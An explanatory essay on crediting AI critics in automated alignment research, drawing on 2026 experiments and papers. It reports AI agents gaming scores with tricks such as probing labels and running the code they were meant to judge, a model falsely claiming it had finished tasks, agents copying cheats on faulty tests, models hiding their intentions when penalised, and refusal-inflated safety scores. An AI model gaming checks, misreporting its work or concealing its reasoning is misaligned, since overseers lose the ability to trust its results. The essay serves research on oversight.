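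A smaller experiment measured how much human approval helped. With the fixed code in place, seven of 20 runs failed without human approval and four of 20 failed with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the fixed code, human approval also reduced failures, from 14 of 20 runs to nine.

Zhu and colleagues could make their measure harder to game by reporting three numbers for each system: sound studies published, flawed studies published, and studies refused. They could also mix a random sample of the refused studies with published ones and give them to economists who do not know which were refused. If the economists would have published a quarter of the refused studies, a quarter of the refusals should not count as successes.

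## Crediting AI systems that do alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to check that they do. AI companies want AI to do more of this work because models are improving quickly and experienced researchers are scarce.

A critic that finds a fault in alignment research might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that had wrongly passed its safety tests. But in two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, researchers judged each team of AI agents by the best method it found and gave no credit for catching mistakes.

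### Judged by the best result

In the April experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a small model labels training data for a larger one and gets many of the labels wrong. The agents had to find a way to train the larger model to do better than the small one. The small model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

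The agents' score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

where *w* is the accuracy of the small model, *c* is the accuracy of the large model when it learns from correct labels, and *s* is its accuracy with the agents' method. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

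The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, and used that instead of the teacher's labels. In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Agents also worked out some of the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, says the team detected and disqualified the entries but does not give a number. Each disqualification kept a false result out of the study, but the headline figure of 0.97 does not reflect how many there were.

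The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study it had scored 0.78, not 0.97.) The method relied on the untrained model having clear preferences between answers, but the model's preferences were too weak on the production data. A critic pointing this out beforehand would have saved the researchers a failed trial but earned nothing under the April scoring.

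Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes the August experiment. Teams of five agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring on three to five benchmarks. Each team tried roughly 150 methods, and the researchers reported the best one.

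For all ten problems, the top method also reduced the misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, although the researchers had no chance to revise theirs. In a separate test, training data created by Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, close to the released version's 72%, so the failure on Sonnet 4 does not mean that such methods always fail on production models.

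Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of three points, the highest would be about eight points above the average by luck. The researchers also audited some of the methods by having another AI model try to provoke the misbehaviour in conversation. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the tested model scored 7.5 for deception before training, 5.4 with a method from the middle of the ranking and 5.7 with the winner. For deception, the agents' progress beyond the middle of the ranking therefore made no measurable difference, although the audit covered only four methods for each of two problems.

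### What the rejections were worth

Each agent's idea went through several checks before the final ranking. One AI monitor read the code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's paper. After training, a capability check rejected any model that had become significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

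Chen and colleagues do not say how many methods these checks rejected in the ten main runs. In a side experiment, three larger teams proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453, of which 405 passed the final checks. The other 735 were never scored, and the paper does not show how many of them a monitor blocked and how many the agents abandoned.

In each of two longer runs, 12 agents spent a week trying to reduce ten problems at once in a larger model. Since a model can look safer just by refusing more often, the researchers also rejected any version that was significantly more reluctant than the original to help with harmless requests.

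| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Versions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Versions rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for refusing too much | 69 | 84 |
| Best score among accepted versions | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Best score among rejected versions | 48.02 | 54.42 |

Without the refusal check, the version that scored 48.02 would have won the GLM run. That version was safer than the actual winner on nine of the ten measures, but it rated 1.87 for needless refusals on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with the winner's 1.05. We can say what the check prevented in this case because the researchers had trained and scored the rejected version.

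Most rejections did not affect which version won. In the Qwen run, only 12 of the 90 rejected versions had scored higher than the winner. The other 78 would have lost anyway, although agents might have copied ideas from them if they had passed.

The Qwen run also shows how one check can back up another. The arithmetic test contributed to 24 rejections, but all 12 high-scoring rejects also failed the refusal check. The same version would have won without the arithmetic test, so the test's removal credit for that choice is zero. Without the refusal check, the arithmetic test would still have rejected the four highest scorers, and a version scoring 42.81 would have won. That version was safer than the actual winner on nine of the ten measures, and its refusal rating was only 0.019 higher. Some people would have preferred it, so rejecting it may have been a false alarm.

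The capability check in the main runs could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. It passed all ten winning methods, even though instruction-following scores fell with every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

### Errors that nobody notices

These checks worked because researchers could measure refusals and arithmetic. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research has no such measure. For example, someone has to decide what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more capable one. That question has no clear criteria for a good answer, and people's judgement may be wrong in consistent ways.

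They use "overall safety assessment" to mean an estimate of how likely a company's next model is to be *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that such an assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents that did the research were not scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. Because agents share training data and often the same underlying model, many may make the same mistake.

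Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when a company combines the results of many studies. Suppose the company initially estimates a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. Ten papers report reassuring results, each of which a safe model would be certain to produce and a scheming model would have a 50% chance of producing. If the papers are independent, a scheming model would produce all ten results only once in 1,024 times, so the estimate falls to about 0.02%. The table shows how the estimate should change if a critic finds a fault.

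| What the critic shows | Estimated chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| No fault | 0.02% |
| One paper is worthless | 0.05% |
| There is a 10% chance that all ten share an assumption that makes them worthless | 2.5% |
| All ten papers are worthless | 20% |

A log would record each of these faults as one catch. But the fault in a single paper hardly matters, while even a 10% chance of a shared fault makes the estimate about 100 times higher.

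The more valuable catch is also harder to verify, because the people who judge it overlooked the assumption themselves and may reject the criticism for the same reason. In most sciences, later experiments and experience eventually expose a mistake. In alignment research, the clearest evidence might come only after the company has released the model, when it could be too late. A second AI model may not help if it shares the assumption.

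Bowkis and colleagues argue this point but do not measure how often such errors occur in alignment research. They do cite evidence that current models misreport their work. For instance, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Such false claims are easy to catch, but it remains uncertain how many subtler errors reviewers miss.

### Judging the objection or the critic

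In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a physicist can evaluate a string theory textbook by checking its equations, while someone who knows no physics can still ask who wrote it and how carefully they worked. In practice, most evaluation combines the two.

Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can check it. In some research, including both Anthropic experiments, the goal is to improve a number. Other research resembles ordinary science, where people argue about what a result means but can run another experiment. In conceptual research, such as working out which dangers a safety plan should cover, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

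How a laboratory judges an AI critic may depend on whether it can test the critic's objection. If the critic objects that a method will fail on another benchmark, the laboratory can run the benchmark. An objection that a safety plan overlooks a danger may be harder to test, so the laboratory may have to rely on how often the critic has been right about things people could check. But a critic with a good record on benchmarks may be poor at conceptual arguments. Carlsmith notes that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and that this evidence may be harder to get for an AI.

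Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. AI agents could do a great deal of this research to improve the methods for checking the rest. Companies also have a commercial reason to develop better evaluation, because they need it to automate other valuable work.

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that people can train an agent to look for the truth without knowing the answer themselves. They would grade how it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, using questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. They would then test whether the agent can rediscover results they had kept out of its training data. The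 agent would only have to reach better conclusions than people would without it.

A laboratory could grade critics the same way. Suppose a critic suspects that a model seems safer only because it refuses more requests, and a test shows that the model still helps with harmless ones. The critic would earn credit for withdrawing the objection and lose credit for repeating it in other words. The grader doesn't need to know the result in advance.

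One reader objected that the real danger is work that is hard to tell from good work because its faults are so subtle. They found that correcting a language model's mathematics or code could take longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer replied that agents trained to find subtle mistakes would find them, to the extent that people can identify those mistakes during training. That condition excludes the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues most. Clymer also accepted that the method would fail if the agents were only pretending to seek the truth.

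### Ways to credit a critic

A laboratory could plant flaws in sound alignment studies and count how many a critic finds, as Litvak did with psychology papers. For instance, it could put benchmark questions into the training data or report the best of 20 runs as if it were the only one. *Auditing Sabotage Bench* (Gan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for detecting and fixing deliberate sabotage in machine-learning code.

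But a list of flaws written before the April experiment would have omitted the agents' tricks, because none of the researchers had predicted them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest prompting an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, then having a team of people try to find them with AI help. The agent might invent flaws that people would not, and it could put the same false assumption into ten papers to test whether anyone notices. The test would still leave out errors that neither people nor AI models can come up with.

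Testers do not need to invent flaws if they replay real findings that researchers later overturned. The August study already contains suitable material. One team tried to improve a model's score on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another. Testers could show a critic only the 70.9% result and ask it to predict the other two.

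Like a replay of software incidents, a replay of alignment research would have to include sound cases (here, methods that did carry over) and use results that were not in the critic's training data. Alignment is a young field with few such results, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models, whose training data includes less of the research. A more serious problem is that a replay includes only errors that somebody eventually found, so it will miss the most dangerous ones if they go unnoticed.

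A laboratory could also run a random sample of the ideas its critic rejects. This takes little compute with small models. At half an hour each, training 74 of the 735 methods that never reached scoring would take 37 hours on one chip. Some would probably do well, since Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. A critic that made the same predictions might have rejected those ideas.

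However, a good score does not always mean the critic was wrong. A method that trains on benchmark questions would probably score well, which is why the monitor has to block it. Some rejected ideas are also too dangerous to try on a powerful model, and conceptual ideas produce no score.

The result can also depend on which score the laboratory uses. Chen and colleagues repeated two of their runs with an extra AI judge that rejected any idea it found too predictable. For sycophancy, the run with this judge scored higher on the benchmark than the original run but did worse in the audit. For power-seeking, the run with the judge matched the original's benchmark score and did far better in the audit. They did only one run of each kind, so chance could explain these differences.

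Rewarding a critic whenever a revision scores higher, as Xie and colleagues did with computer programs, would have backfired in the GLM run. A critic that persuaded an agent to stop its model from refusing harmless requests might have lowered the score from 48 to about 22. The reward would have to penalise those refusals, and someone would first have to realise that they mattered.

Finally, a laboratory could credit a critic when its objection changes a decision. Staff would write down what they planned to do, read the objection and then decide. Suppose a company delays a release if the estimated chance of scheming is above 1%. In the example with ten papers, a critic that showed one was worthless would get no credit, because the estimate would rise only to 0.05%. A critic that showed all ten might share a false assumption would get credit, because the company would then delay the release.

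But a persuasive false alarm also changes decisions. Two critics that made the same objection would both get no credit, as with removal credit. Critics would also gain by holding back early advice, as with payment per catch, here until the final meeting.

The laboratory could combine this approach with planted flaws to tell good changes from bad ones. Suppose reviewers read 40 flawed and 40 sound safety assessments, with the critic's comments attached to a random half of each. They approve 16 of the 20 flawed assessments without comments and 6 of the 20 with them. Of the sound assessments, they approve 18 of the 20 without comments and 14 of the 20 with them. The critic has prevented ten bad approvals and four good ones.

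In practice, serious flaws may be much rarer. If one in 20 assessments had one, the same critic would prevent 25 bad approvals and needlessly delay 190 good ones for every 1,000 assessments. The critic would be worth using if a bad approval were more than about eight times as harmful as a needless delay, which is easy to believe for a model that might be scheming.

### Does a catch deter the next mistake?

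Catching a mistake is worth more if it also discourages others from making the same one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this using programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code that cheated the test and to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

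In another experiment, an AI reviewer read 172 cheats and rejected 171. For each cheat, another agent then read a record that included the cheat and the reviewer's verdict. Of these 172 agents, 59 (34%) cheated too.

Whether the rejections deterred cheating depends on what they are compared with. At the 7% rate, about 12 of the 172 agents would have cheated, so seeing a rejected cheat seems to have led about 47 more to cheat. But without the reviewer, an automatic check would have accepted the cheats because they passed the tests. In Vaid's team experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, which would be about 162 of the 172. Compared with that, the reviewer prevented about 100 further cheats. Both estimates are rough because they combine separate experiments.

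Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings worked better when they came early. When the record showed one cheat without a verdict, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message in the team's chat naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning once the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

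Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A laboratory would therefore have to measure deterrence with its own agents, by comparing how often they repeat a mistake with and without a warning.

Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. Removing too much could slow the research, because agents also learn useful things from one another. When Chen and colleagues kept agents from seeing each other's results, the best score for sycophancy was 17.1% instead of 23.3%, although each figure comes from a single run.

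Punishing agents for considering a mistake could also do harm. Vaid cites research in which models kept cheating but learned to hide their intentions after researchers penalised them for reasoning about cheating. In the August study, a monitor rated each agent's log for suspicious behaviour from 1 to 5. An agent that considered a shortcut and decided against it could get a 3, while one that never mentioned a shortcut could get a 1. Only ratings of 4 or 5 counted as cheating, so the agent's openness did not count against it. But if a laboratory penalised agents in training based on these ratings, they would get a smaller penalty if their logs left out the mistakes they had stopped themselves from making.
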